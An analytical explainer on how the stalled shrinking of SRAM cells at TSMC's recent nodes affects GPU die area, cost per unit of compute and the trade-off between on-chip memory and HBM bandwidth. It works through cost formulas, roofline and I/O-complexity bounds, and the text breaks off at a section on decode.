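# Consequences of stalled SRAM scaling for GPU design and the cost of AI compute

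## What SRAM does in an AI chip, and what has stopped shrinking

Static random-access memory, or SRAM, is fast memory built on the same piece of silicon as a processor's arithmetic circuits. An SRAM cell usually stores one bit in six transistors and keeps it for as long as the power stays on. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of most computers, needs only one transistor and a capacitor per bit, so it is much denser and cheaper. It is also slower, and manufacturers generally make it as separate chips. The processors that train and run AI models, including the graphics processing units (GPUs) sold by Nvidia and AMD and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), have SRAM inside the processor and DRAM next to it.

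For decades, SRAM and logic (the circuits that do the computing) shrank together with each new generation of manufacturing, so designers could fit more of both on a chip. Since about 2020, the SRAM cell has almost stopped shrinking, while logic has kept shrinking. Whether this matters for the price of AI computing depends on what the memory is for and on what exactly has stalled, because two measures of SRAM size are in use and they give different results.

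### Why an AI chip needs memory of its own

Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large matrices. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 multiplications per second on two-byte numbers, a rate within reach of current AI processors. If it had to fetch both factors from outside the chip for every multiplication, it would need 4 × 10^15 bytes, or 4,000 terabytes, per second. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacks of DRAM dies placed beside the processor in the same package. *ISSCC 2026* (Ahmad, Wong and Nishball, 2026) describes a Samsung HBM4 stack that holds 36 gigabytes and delivers 3.3 terabytes per second. The chip would need about 1,200 such stacks, but real chips have room for about ten.

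On-chip memory holds numbers between uses, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them again each time. When a chip multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, it uses each number in 1,000 multiplications. Keeping the number nearby after the first fetch can avoid most of the other 999 fetches. On-chip memory comes in several layers because a small memory close to the arithmetic units is faster than a large one further away.

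The innermost layer of memory on a GPU is the register file, which holds the values in immediate use. A modern GPU has a hundred or more similar cores, each with a register file of roughly 256 kilobytes that the arithmetic units can read almost at once. Next comes the level-1 (L1) cache, which is about the same size per core and has a delay of some thirty clock cycles. A cache is memory that the hardware fills automatically with recently used data. All cores share a level-2 (L2) cache of tens of megabytes, or more than a hundred in some designs, with a delay of a couple of hundred cycles. The HBM comes last, with tens to hundreds of gigabytes and a delay of five hundred cycles or more. These figures are only rough and change from one generation to the next. TSMC's *Memory*, a summary on the research site of the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, gives a single round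 figure: DRAM is about ten times slower than SRAM. That ratio is fair for the outer cache but greatly understates the gap between DRAM and registers.

A matrix multiplication uses all these layers in turn. The program cuts both matrices into blocks called tiles and brings one tile of each from HBM through the L2 cache into the L1 level. From there the cores load smaller pieces into registers, multiply them and add the products to running sums. These sums stay in the registers while the next tiles arrive, and only the finished sums go back to HBM. The larger the tiles that fit on the chip, the more multiplications the cores can do with each byte fetched.

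TPUs follow the same principle with less automatic machinery. A TPU has a few large cores instead of many small ones, and in its matrix unit each multiplier passes numbers to its neighbour, so one read from memory serves a whole row of multipliers. Instead of an L1 cache it has a scratchpad, which is on-chip memory that software fills explicitly. Google calls the main one VMEM, for vector memory, and its size ranges from tens of megabytes to somewhat over a hundred. Some generations add a second, larger scratchpad called CMEM. The compiler can decide in advance what goes there and when because a neural network's memory accesses are largely predictable. Nigel Drego, chief technology officer of the processor designer Quadric, argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Memory Wall Gets Higher* that AI inference engines of this kind can do without data caches and the fast, power-hungry SRAM that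 caches need for bookkeeping. Quadric sells such designs, so he has an interest in the claim, but a scratchpad does spend less of its area on bookkeeping. It is still made of SRAM cells, though, and managing them in software doesn't make them smaller.

### Two measures of SRAM size

A die is the rectangle of silicon that becomes one chip, and a factory prints many of them on each wafer. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC's recent nodes are called N5, N3 and N2, which people read as 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, although no part of the transistor has to be that size. N3 came in two main variants, the original N3B and a more relaxed N3E. The largest die that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, known as the reticle limit, is about 850 square millimetres. Large AI processors are close to this size. Because they have little room to grow, memory that doesn't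 shrink takes up area that could have gone to arithmetic, unless designers include less of it and, as Semiconductor Engineering points out, rely more on external memory.

Bitcell area is the silicon area of one SRAM cell, in square micrometres (µm²). Foundries, the companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs, usually quote it for their smallest cell, the high-density one, and they also offer a larger high-current cell for memories that have to be fast. But cells alone are of no use. A working block of SRAM, or macro, also contains the circuits that select a row, sense the faint signal of a stored bit and drive new values in. Macro density counts the bits per square millimetre of the complete block, surrounding circuits included. The two measures are connected:

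macro density = (share of the macro that cells occupy) ÷ (bitcell area)

An SRAM macro can become denser without its cells shrinking if the surrounding circuits shrink or each one serves more cells. Much of the confusion about whether SRAM "still scales" comes from mistaking higher macro density for smaller cells.

### TSMC's cells from N5 to N2

Concern about SRAM scaling dates from December 2022, when TSMC presented its 3-nanometre technology at the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), the main conference on transistor technology. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) compared the new SRAM cells with those of N5 and found hardly any difference in size. The table combines WikiChip Fuse's figures, TSMC's own figures for N2, and a density for the N5 generation from Lammers, who covered a later TSMC presentation for the trade magazine Semiconductor Digest.

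| Node | High-density bitcell (µm²) | Macro density (megabits per mm²) | Origin of the density figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 0.021 | 32 | Lammers |
| N3B | 0.0199 | 33.55 | estimate by WikiChip Fuse |
| N3E | 0.021 | 31.8 | estimate by WikiChip Fuse |
| N2 | 0.021 | 38.1 | TSMC |

N3B shrank the SRAM cell by 5 percent, but N3E, the variant most customers were expected to use, returned it to its previous size. TSMC said that transistor density across the whole chip rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 over the same step. Intel's SRAM scaling slowed too. WikiChip Fuse noted that Intel's cells used to shrink to between 0.5 and 0.6 of their former area each generation, but shrank only to between 0.7 and 0.8 with the Intel 4 process.

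The N2 entry needs explaining because a different number is still in wide use. In late 2024, ahead of that year's IEDM, Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* gave the N2 cell as about 0.0175 µm², which would have been a shrink of a sixth, and attributed the figure to TSMC's forthcoming paper. A contributor to SemiWiki, a chip industry forum, remarked that the cell figure appeared only in that article; the conference's own announcement mentioned just a macro density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre. A few months later, TSMC's circuit designers published the design. Their summary on TSMC's research site gives a high-density cell of 0.021 µm² and a density 1.1 times that of the previous node.

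The source of the 0.0175 figure is not documented, but someone may well have calculated it from the macro density. Scaling the old cell size of 0.021 by the ratio of the macro densities, 31.8 to 38.1, gives 0.0175. That calculation assumes the surrounding circuits take up the same share of the area as before, which is not true in N2. The designers' own figure of 0.021 should carry more weight than a preview's, so it is the better one to use.

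*Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025), a report on TSMC's talk at the International Solid-State Circuits Conference (ISSCC), describes how the macro got denser. The cells in one column of an SRAM array share a wire, the bitline. When the circuit reads one cell, that cell's current has to stand out against the leakage from all the others on the wire, which limits how many cells the wire can serve. The limit was 256 with the older finFET transistors. N2 raised it to 512 by introducing nanosheet transistors, whose gate surrounds the channel completely, so they leak less relative to the current they carry when switched on. TSMC then joined two banks of 512 rows to work almost as one array of 1,024, so that fewer sensing and driving circuits serve the same number of bits. The longer wires have more resistance and capacitance, which the designers countered by moving some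 helper circuits to the far end of the array.

This source of gains is limited. If cells of 0.021 µm² filled the entire macro, leaving no room for the circuits needed to read them, density would be 45.4 megabits per square millimetre (taking a megabit as 1,024 × 1,024 bits, in line with how TSMC states the capacity of its test macro). That is only 19 percent higher than the 38.1 of TSMC's macro. Cells already occupy about 84 percent of that macro's area, up from roughly 76 percent one generation earlier.

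Designers also trade density against speed and energy use. At the VLSI Symposium (2026), TSMC engineers presented another 2-nanometre SRAM, designed for low energy per access. Its density was 37.4 megabits per square millimetre, slightly below that of the earlier design. Semiconductor Packaging News' *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* reports that Synopsys, a supplier of chip-design software and ready-made circuit blocks, reached a similar density with the older finFETs, but at less than half the speed. A record macro density therefore depends on the design as well as the node, and the fast memories inside a GPU may be much less dense.

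The high-current cell is more relevant to those fast memories, and the best evidence on it comes from MediaTek, a chip designer that has TSMC make its chips. According to Ahmad and colleagues, a comparison MediaTek presented at ISSCC in 2026 showed that logic area fell by 40 percent from N5 to N2, while the six-transistor high-current cell shrank by only 2 percent. An eight-transistor version shrank by 18 percent. MediaTek was promoting its own replacement cell, so it had a reason to make the standard ones look bad, but its numbers agree with TSMC's. The 40 percent fall in logic area means 1.67 times the density over two node steps, which is about what TSMC had advertised for the single step from N5 to N3. The two figures may rest on different mixes of circuits, but the gap between logic and memory scaling is probably narrower than TSMC's headline numbers suggest.

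### What the engineers say, and what comes after N2

Rahul Thukral, who oversees embedded-memory products at Synopsys, told Semiconductor Engineering that recent gains in SRAM come from shrinking the macro's decode and control circuits along with other logic, "despite non-scaling of bitcells". Gopi Ranganathan of Cadence said cell density improves by less than 15 percent per generation at 2 nanometres and below, compared with the usual 50 to 100 percent from the 65-nanometre node down to 5 nanometres.

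Thukral's colleague Daryl Seitzer explains that SRAM is physically hard to shrink because reading and writing place conflicting requirements on the cell's six transistors. Those that open the cell must be weak enough for a read to leave the stored bit unchanged, yet strong enough for a write to flip it. Random differences between transistors have a larger effect as the transistors get smaller, which upsets this balance. The contacts inside the cell are also now so narrow that, in Ranganathan's view, the manufacturing tools and the need for acceptable yields prevent much further shrinking.

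Neither company treats the halt in cell shrinkage as permanent. Designers can widen a finFET only by adding whole fins, so they can adjust the balance between transistors only in coarse steps. Nanosheets can be almost any width, and Thukral expects this freedom to produce smaller cells in the nodes after the first 2-nanometre generation. Intel's experience offers some support. LaPedus reports that Intel's 18A process, which also uses nanosheets, cut the area of the high-density cell to 0.88 of its finFET predecessor's. But that brought Intel to 0.021 µm², the size TSMC had reached with N5.

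The newest foundry figure goes further. A14 is the TSMC node that follows the N2 family, with production due in 2028, and TSMC prepared a paper on it for the IEDM of December 2026. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026) reports a bitcell below 0.017 µm², the smallest in the world. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *TSMC, 1.4나노 개발 공개·삼성은 2나노 고도화⋯AI칩 수주 경쟁*, traces the same number to the abstract that TSMC submitted. Measured against 0.021, as Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* calculates, this is a reduction of more than 19 percent. (Against the mistaken 0.0175 it would be a mere 3 percent, which is one reason to get the N2 figure right.)

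A reduction of that size would match the reduction in logic area. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* gives A14 a logic density 1.23 times that of N2, so a given logic circuit also loses about 19 percent of its area. The SRAM claim is at least consistent with the 1.2-fold increase in overall chip density that TSMC announced, which assumes a chip of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits. If only the logic shrank, such a chip would become 1.10 times denser. If the SRAM also shrank by 19 percent and the analog circuits stayed the same size, it would become 1.18 times denser.

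The A14 figure is still a claim about a process two years from production, and Semiconductor Engineering warns that SRAM in wide use has tended to fall short of the results foundries published beforehand. If A14 does deliver, the area of the SRAM cell will have shrunk by a fifth in the eight years since TSMC began volume production of N5 in 2020. Logic area will have shrunk by half, based on MediaTek's numbers up to N2 and TSMC's after that. In the AI chips that customers can buy before 2028, the cell is in effect the same size as in 2020, though a megabyte of the densest SRAM takes up perhaps a sixth less silicon than it did then.

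The price of AI compute can keep falling for other reasons, even if on-die memory contributes nothing to the decline. The question is whether, and by how much, flat SRAM density makes AI compute more expensive than it would have been if SRAM had kept pace with logic.

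## Area arithmetic: what flat SRAM does to the cost of a shrinking chip

When part of a chip stops shrinking, the whole chip shrinks more slowly. WikiChip Fuse made a simple estimate of this effect for a hypothetical chip in the 2022 article that drew attention to TSMC's flat SRAM cell. The chip has 10 billion transistors, 40 percent in SRAM and 60 percent in logic, and no analog circuits. On N16, TSMC's 16-nanometre process, it measures about 255 square millimetres (mm²), including 45 mm² of SRAM, or 17.6 percent. On N5 the same design measures 56 mm², with 22.5 percent SRAM. On N3 it measures 44 mm². All of that last reduction comes from the logic, because the SRAM still occupies 12.58 mm², now nearly 30 percent of the chip.

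The percentages follow from the areas, but the areas themselves are doubtful. Four billion transistors, at six per cell, make 667 million cells. At 0.021 µm² each, the cells alone need 14.0 mm², which is more than the example allows for the memory. At the macro density in the same article, 31.8 megabits per mm², the memory would take up 20 mm². The logic area, by contrast, looks too large. It shrinks from 43.4 mm² on N5 to 31.4 mm² on N3, a density gain of only 1.38 times, although the article gives a gain of at least 1.6 times for N3. WikiChip Fuse did warn that its N3 values were not fully confirmed.

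Five months later, WikiChip's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023) gave a better figure for the densest N3E logic, 215.6 million transistors per mm², which is 1.56 times the density on N5. With that figure and 20 mm² of SRAM, the imaginary chip measures 63 mm² on N5 and 48 mm² on N3E. The SRAM's share of the area rises from 32 to 42 percent, so the published example understated the problem.

The corrected numbers also show that logic has caught up with SRAM in transistor density. On N16, SRAM held three times as many transistors per mm² as logic, by WikiChip Fuse's figures. On N3E, a complete SRAM macro holds about 200 million transistors per mm², slightly fewer than the densest logic.

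### From area to cost

The same reasoning works for any chip. Call the SRAM share of the old die *s*, and the factor by which logic density rises *g*. If the SRAM doesn't shrink at all, then

new area ÷ old area = s + (1 − s)/g

The SRAM keeps its area, and the logic, which filled the remaining 1 − s, shrinks by the factor g. However dense the logic becomes, the chip can't get smaller than its SRAM. Foundries charge by the wafer, so the silicon cost of a chip is roughly its area times the price of a wafer per unit of area. If wafers on the new node cost *w* times as much, then

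new cost ÷ old cost = w × (s + (1 − s)/g)

*TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022), published by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that moving from N5 to N3E raised density by 56 percent and the wafer price by about 35 percent. It described the result as an improvement of about 15 percent in cost per transistor, the weakest for a major node in more than 50 years. That figure is the increase in transistors per dollar (1.56 ÷ 1.35 = 1.16), and on these estimates the cost of each transistor fell by 13 percent.

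That is the saving for a chip made only of logic. The table applies the formulas to such a chip and to chips with SRAM shares of 11 and 28 percent, a low and a high estimate for large AI processors.

| SRAM share of the die on N5 | Area of the same design on N3E | Silicon cost on N3E | Extra cost compared with SRAM that shrinks like logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 64 percent | 87 percent | none |
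| 11 percent | 68 percent | 92 percent | 6 percent |
| 28 percent | 74 percent | 100 percent | 16 percent |

At an SRAM share of 11 percent, the cost saving from moving a chip from N5 to N3E drops from 13 to 8 percent. At 28 percent the saving is zero, and any chip with a larger share of SRAM costs more on N3E than on N5.

The last column is the most useful for the price of AI compute because it isolates the effect of the memory. If SRAM had shrunk as much as logic, the whole design would have shrunk to 1/g of its old area. Dividing the actual area by that gives 1 + s(g − 1), so the penalty for flat SRAM is s(g − 1), regardless of the wafer price. A chip that is 11 percent SRAM costs 6 percent more than it would have if its SRAM had shrunk too.

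The SRAM share in these formulas is the share on the older node. A design that is 28 percent SRAM on N5 is 38 percent SRAM on N3E, and using the second number would overstate the penalty. The share has to come from the memory capacities and floorplans of real chips.

### How firm the inputs are

Evidence for the 35 percent rise in wafer price is thin. Patel and Ahmad took the figure from industry rumours and checked it against TSMC's announced spending in Arizona, where each unit of N3 capacity costs 38 to 55 percent more to build than a unit of N5 capacity. WikiChip's "36% intrinsic cost increase" probably doesn't confirm the figure, because it seems to be a rise in the number of extreme-ultraviolet lithography layers, the most expensive kind of patterning, rather than in the price of a wafer. WikiChip estimates that N3B needs 25 of these layers, nearly 80 percent more than N5, so N5 would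 have 14. N3E has 19, which is 36 percent more than 14.

In June 2026, TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise 3-nanometre prices by up to 15 percent in the second half of the year because it couldn't meet demand. 董, in *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, says that TSMC has since imposed the increase on the N3 processes in shortest supply. If N5 prices haven't changed, w would now be about 1.55. Logic would then cost as much per transistor on N3E as on N5, while a chip with 11 percent SRAM would cost 6 percent more than on N5, and one with 28 percent would cost 15 percent more.

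More price increases are due in 2027. 董 expects 5 to 10 percent on N2, N3 and N5, which would barely change the price ratio between nodes. *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports a further 10 to 15 percent for customers who want more high-performance chips than they originally ordered. According to the latest report, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026), Taiwanese chip designers are already receiving notices of higher prices.

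A cost model by the analyst Ben Bajarin suggests that the trend has reversed. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) calculates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to manufacture on N5 and about $11 on A16, a relative of N2 that delivers power through the back of the wafer. He places the reversal at N2, since cost per transistor was flat or falling slightly up to N3E. The $11 is the middle of a range from the high single digits to the low teens, and Bajarin puts more weight on the direction of the change than on the exact figure. His model includes yield, equipment costs and the density that designs actually achieve. Flat SRAM limits that density, but his published figures don't show how much this adds to the cost.

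The logic gain of 1.56 is also a best case for the process. Patel and Ahmad's figure is for an Arm processor core built from the densest of three arrangements of N3E cells. They found that cost per transistor stays flat or gets worse with the faster arrangements. According to WikiChip, N3E's high-performance cells reach 124 million transistors per mm², against 215.6 million for the densest. A smaller logic gain makes the new node worse value, but it also narrows the gap between logic and SRAM, so the penalty for flat SRAM shrinks.

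Good design can still fit more compute into the same area. Ahmad and colleagues report that AMD doubled the matrix throughput of each core of its MI355X GPU within the same total area when it moved from N5 to N3P, a refinement of N3E. The new process supplied most of the gain in transistor density. AMD also added its own logic cells, packed them more tightly and let different number formats share some of their circuits. None of these measures shrinks an SRAM cell, so such improvements increase the demand for memory on a die without making room for it.

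Analog circuits hardly shrink either. An AI processor has many of them in its connections to HBM and to other chips. On Microsoft's Maia 200 accelerator, these connections line all four sides of the die. In the cost formula, the analog share is added to the SRAM share. TSMC's reference chip is 30 percent SRAM and 20 percent analog circuits, so half its area would not shrink, and it would cost 11 percent more on N3E.

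Patel and Ahmad are more optimistic about that chip. They give it a density gain of 1.3, which keeps its cost nearly flat. If half the chip doesn't shrink, the logic would have to become 1.86 times as dense to reach that gain, so TSMC's figure presumably includes some shrinkage of the analog circuits or a higher estimate for logic. A gain of 1.6 across the same chip would require logic four times as dense, so the factor of 1.6 to 1.7 that WikiChip Fuse quoted for the whole chip must describe logic alone.

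Analog circuits make less difference to the penalty for flat SRAM. If they cover 20 percent of the die and never shrink, the penalty falls from 6 to 5.5 percent for a chip with 11 percent SRAM, and from 16 to 14 percent for one with 28 percent.

Yield, the share of dies that work, could change the estimate more. A smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. If there are 0.1 random defects per square centimetre and any defect ruins the die, 55 percent of 600 mm² dies work. Moving such a die with 28 percent SRAM to N3E shrinks it to 445 mm² and raises the yield to 64 percent. Each working die then costs 14 percent less, even though the cost per die hasn't changed. But that saving would disappear if N3E had 35 percent more defects per unit of area.

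Real chips don't follow this model closely. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node* points out that SRAM cells have defects just as logic cells do, but manufacturers build spare rows into SRAM arrays and can switch off faulty cores, which keeps many defects from making the die unusable.

The same formula applies to the longer step from N5 to N2. With MediaTek's logic gain of 1.67 and its nearly unchanged high-current cell, the penalty is 7 percent at an SRAM share of 11 percent, and 19 percent at a share of 28 percent. TSMC's densest N2 macro, described in LaPedus's report, holds about 1.2 times as many bits per mm² as WikiChip Fuse estimates for N3E. If a chip could use that macro for all its memory, the penalty would be only 4 percent at the lower share and 11 percent at the higher one. For the fast memories in a GPU, the penalty is probably closer to the 7 and 19 percent figures.

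### When the die is already full size

The arithmetic so far is for the same chip made smaller on the new node. Makers of large AI processors usually want a faster chip instead, and they fill a die near the reticle limit in each generation. *The Future of Memory* (2025) argues, for processors in general, that on-chip caches can't grow faster than chip area under that limit.

If the designer keeps the same amount of SRAM per unit of compute, the number of units that fit on the die rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/g), where s is the SRAM share of the N5 die's area and g is the density gain for the rest of the die. With 11 percent SRAM, the N3E die holds 1.47 times as much compute as the N5 die. With 28 percent, it holds 1.35 times as much, compared with 1.56 times if SRAM had shrunk as much as the logic. Since the wafer also costs 1.35 times as much, the chip with 28 percent SRAM provides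 no more compute per dollar of silicon than before.

Keeping total SRAM capacity fixed avoids this loss. The SRAM and logic keep their old areas, and compute rises by the full factor of 1.56, but each unit of compute has 36 percent less SRAM. Specifications that list only peak arithmetic speed would not show the effects of the stall, such as more traffic to HBM or arithmetic units waiting for data.

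Besides relying more on HBM, a designer can move the SRAM to a separate chiplet, a small die that shares a package with others, and make that chiplet on an older node. Patel and Ahmad expected many companies to do this, and Tom's Hardware named it as a way to contain costs. It saves money because a megabyte of SRAM takes up the same area on N5 as on N3E, but the N5 wafer is 26 percent cheaper. Moving all the SRAM would lower the cost of a design with 28 percent SRAM from 100 to 90 percent of its N5 cost, and the cost of one with 11 percent SRAM from 92 to 88 percent.

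The main die would also have more room for logic. If SRAM took up 28 percent of the N5 die, a full-size N3E die could hold up to 2.2 times as much compute, with the memory on a companion chiplet about 60 percent as large. This is an upper limit because registers and the innermost caches have to stay next to the arithmetic units, and the estimate leaves out the cost of joining and connecting the dies and the area the connections take up.

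The reticle limit applies to each die, not to the whole product, so a manufacturer can make up for lost compute by adding dies. Ahmad and colleagues call Maia 200 the last major design with a single reticle-sized die; its rivals put two, four or eight compute dies in one package. If each die offers 1.35 times the old compute instead of 1.56 times, reaching the same total takes 16 percent more dies. This is the same penalty as in the table, plus the extra cost of packaging.

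### What else the area could do

The silicon cost of SRAM is the price of the wafer area it occupies. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of that area, which can be much higher on a full-size die. Suppose a processor sells for $30,000 and its main die costs $600 to manufacture, so one percent of the die costs $6. If arithmetic circuits in that area would make the processor half a percent faster, and buyers pay in proportion to speed, the area is worth $150. The difference is large because a faster die makes the whole product more valuable, and the product's price also covers HBM, packaging and the maker's profit. If the die could grow, the designer would add $6 worth of silicon and keep both the memory and the extra logic.

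A shortage of wafers has a similar effect on dies of any size. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes TSMC's N3 capacity as one of the tightest constraints on the supply of AI hardware. It estimates that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000 wafers, would be enough for some 700,000 additional Nvidia Rubin GPUs, or about six per wafer. An N3 wafer costs roughly $25,000 to $27,000, based on 董's figures for N2 and its premium over N3, while a single GPU of this class sells for tens of thousands of dollars. If a design that needs less area lets its maker sell more GPUs, the maker gains more than the price of the area saved. However, the paper notes that those GPUs would also need advanced packaging and HBM, which is scarce too.

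The opportunity cost can also be close to zero. Power supply or memory bandwidth, rather than the number of arithmetic circuits, limits the speed of many AI chips, so adding logic to them would help little. The $150 in the example also does not account for any speed the processor would lose without the SRAM.

In 2007, Agarwal and Levy, in *The KILL Rule for Multicore*, turned this trade-off into a rule for multicore chips. Under the rule, a designer enlarges a cache only if each 1 percent of added core area makes the core at least 1 percent faster. Otherwise the area is better used for more cores, if the program can use them all. KILL stands for "kill if less than linear".

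Agarwal and Levy's worked example is a chip that decodes video. It starts with 100 cores, each with a 512-byte cache that takes up 1 percent of the core. One in four attempts to read or write data misses the cache and takes 300 clock cycles, so a core completes only 0.04 instructions per cycle. A 2-kilobyte cache cuts the misses to 5 percent. Only 97 cores now fit in the same area, but each is about four times as fast. Enlarging the cache keeps raising the chip's total throughput up to 8 kilobytes. Going from 8 to 16 kilobytes makes each core 14 percent larger but only 7 percent faster, so total throughput falls.

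Flat SRAM makes a larger cache harder to justify. If the rest of the core shrank by a factor of 1.56 and the cache didn't, doubling the cache from 8 to 16 kilobytes would make the core 20 percent larger instead of 14 percent. Caches that were barely worth their area on the old node would no longer be worth it on the new one, so the best design would have less memory per core.

The example also shows how widely the value of added memory can vary within a single chip. The first enlargement made each core 325 percent faster for 3 percent more area, while the last gave a percentage speedup only half as large as the percentage increase in area. On AI chips, the value of extra SRAM also depends on the task. In simulations of chips with DRAM stacked on top, *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (2026) found that doubling each core's SRAM shortened prefill,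 the phase in which a language model reads its prompt, by only 3.5 percent on average. On a die that is 11 percent SRAM, doubling the SRAM would take 11 percent more area. Decode, the phase in which the model generates its answer, gained from extra SRAM until each core had 8 megabytes. Whether extra SRAM is worth its area therefore depends on how much data the program can reuse from it, which area calculations can't determine.

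## Theory of data reuse: when off-chip bandwidth can replace on-chip memory

A chip with less SRAM has to fetch the same data from HBM more often. This slows it down only if HBM can't deliver the data in time, so more bandwidth can make up for less SRAM. In training and prefill, a moderate increase in bandwidth replaces a lot of SRAM. Decode reuses little data, so extra SRAM makes hardly any difference until it can hold nearly everything the chips read.

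### The roofline model

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, gave chip designers a simple way to tell whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. It rests on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs per byte it fetches from off-chip memory:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph of speed against intensity, this makes a line that climbs and then runs flat. The corner is at an intensity equal to peak speed divided by bandwidth. Programs to the left of it are memory-bound, and those to the right are compute-bound.

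NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaflops (17.5 × 10^15 operations per second) on 8-bit numbers, with an HBM bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. The corner is therefore at 911 operations per byte, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin reaches 4 petaflops and the corner drops to 208. A preliminary datasheet that NVIDIA issued in June 2026 listed a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, which would put the 8-bit corner at 795.

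When a chip multiplies a matrix by a single vector, it uses each number in the matrix for one multiplication and one addition. With 8-bit numbers that is 2 operations per byte, so Rubin could reach at most 38.4 teraflops, or 0.2 percent of its peak. The intensity is much higher when a chip multiplies two large matrices. *What is your GPU waiting for?*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, gives a figure of 1,365 operations per byte for two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers, which is far to the right of the corner.

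That figure assumes that each matrix crosses between the chip and HBM only once, which requires the chip to keep one whole matrix, about 34 megabytes, in its own memory. With less memory, the chip must fetch some numbers again, and the intensity falls.

### Tiles and the square-root law

The traffic that tiling saves depends on tile size. A chip with room for S numbers can multiply two n-by-n matrices, A and B, by computing one tile of the result at a time and holding the running sums for that tile, b rows by b columns, in its memory. In each round, the chip fetches b numbers from a column of A and b numbers from the matching row of B, multiplies each number from A by each number from B, and adds the b² products to the running sums. The tile is complete after n rounds.

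Each round fetches 2b numbers and performs b² multiplications. The whole calculation has n³ multiplications, so the chip fetches 2n³/b numbers in total. The running sums fill nearly all the space, which makes b roughly √S:

numbers fetched ≈ 2n³/√S

Four times the memory allows a tile with sides twice as long, which halves the traffic.

Hong and Kung (1981), in *I/O Complexity*, proved that no other order of work can do fundamentally better. They modelled a calculation as a game on a diagram in which each point is a number and arrows run from the inputs of each operation to its result. A red pebble on a point means the number is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means it is in slow memory. The player has only S red pebbles, can compute a number only if all its inputs have red pebbles, and tries to copy as few numbers as possible between the two memories.

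In their proof, Hong and Kung divide an arbitrary calculation into stages of S transfers each. In one stage the chip can use at most 2S earlier numbers, S that were already in fast memory and S that it fetches. From these it can form at most on the order of S√S of the n³ products in a matrix multiplication, so the calculation needs at least on the order of n³/(S√S) stages. Each stage has S transfers, so the traffic is at least on the order of n³/√S.

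Later work determined the constant. *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication* (2017) cites an earlier lower bound with a constant of about 1.84. According to *Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019), Smith and van de Geijn then raised the bound to 2n³/√S − 2S, so the tiled method above comes very close to the minimum.

### What bandwidth can replace

Halving the on-chip memory multiplies the traffic by √2, or about 1.4. The table applies this to Rubin's 17.5 petaflops, assuming 8-bit inputs and 32-bit running sums. A tile then takes up 4b² bytes, and the intensity is b operations per byte.

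| On-chip memory for running sums | Side of the tile | HBM bandwidth needed to keep the arithmetic busy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 500 | 35.0 TB/s |
| 2 MB | 707 | 24.7 TB/s |
| 4 MB | 1,000 | 17.5 TB/s |
| 8 MB | 1,414 | 12.4 TB/s |
| 16 MB | 2,000 | 8.8 TB/s |

At Rubin's actual bandwidth, 3.3 megabytes of on-chip memory would be enough. A GPU with a hundred cores and 256 kilobytes of registers per core has about 25 megabytes in its register files alone, so a large GPU seems to have much more than it needs.

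Some of that surplus isn't real, because the registers belong to separate cores. *Red-blue pebbling revisited* also gives a version of the bound, by Irony and colleagues, for p processors that each have a private memory of S numbers. Each processor has to move at least n³/(2√2 p√S) − S numbers. The work is divided among p processors, but S is only one processor's memory, so splitting one large memory into a hundred private ones raises the total traffic about tenfold. On a GPU, the L2 cache handles much of this traffic, since cores working on neighbouring tiles need many of the same rows and columns.

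The square-root law also shows how much extra bandwidth a chip needs when SRAM stops scaling. Suppose a full-size die at the corner of its roofline moves from N5 to N3E and gains 1.56 times the arithmetic. If its SRAM capacity stays the same, it needs 1.56 times the bandwidth. If SRAM capacity also grew by 1.56 times, traffic per operation would fall by a factor of √1.56, and 1.25 times the bandwidth would be enough. Flat SRAM therefore raises the bandwidth requirement by 25 percent over what it would be if SRAM had scaled with arithmetic. A chip with memory to spare needs a smaller increase, or none.

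*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) finds that HBM has become more expensive per unit of bandwidth, so designers are replacing on-chip memory, which has stopped getting cheaper, with off-chip bandwidth that is getting more expensive.

Training and prefill suit this exchange because they process many tokens (words or parts of words) at once. With a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the chip uses each weight 4,096 times, which is ample reuse for tiling. *FengHuang* (2025) calculates that Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

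*FengHuang* also notes that sparse models are moving parts of prefill closer to being memory-bound. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so a 4,096-token prompt gives each expert an average of 128 tokens. With 8-bit weights, this is 256 operations per byte, well below Rubin's 911. The server would have to process about 14,600 tokens together to reach 911. More SRAM wouldn't help, because the chip already fetches each expert's weights only once.

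### Decode: little to reuse

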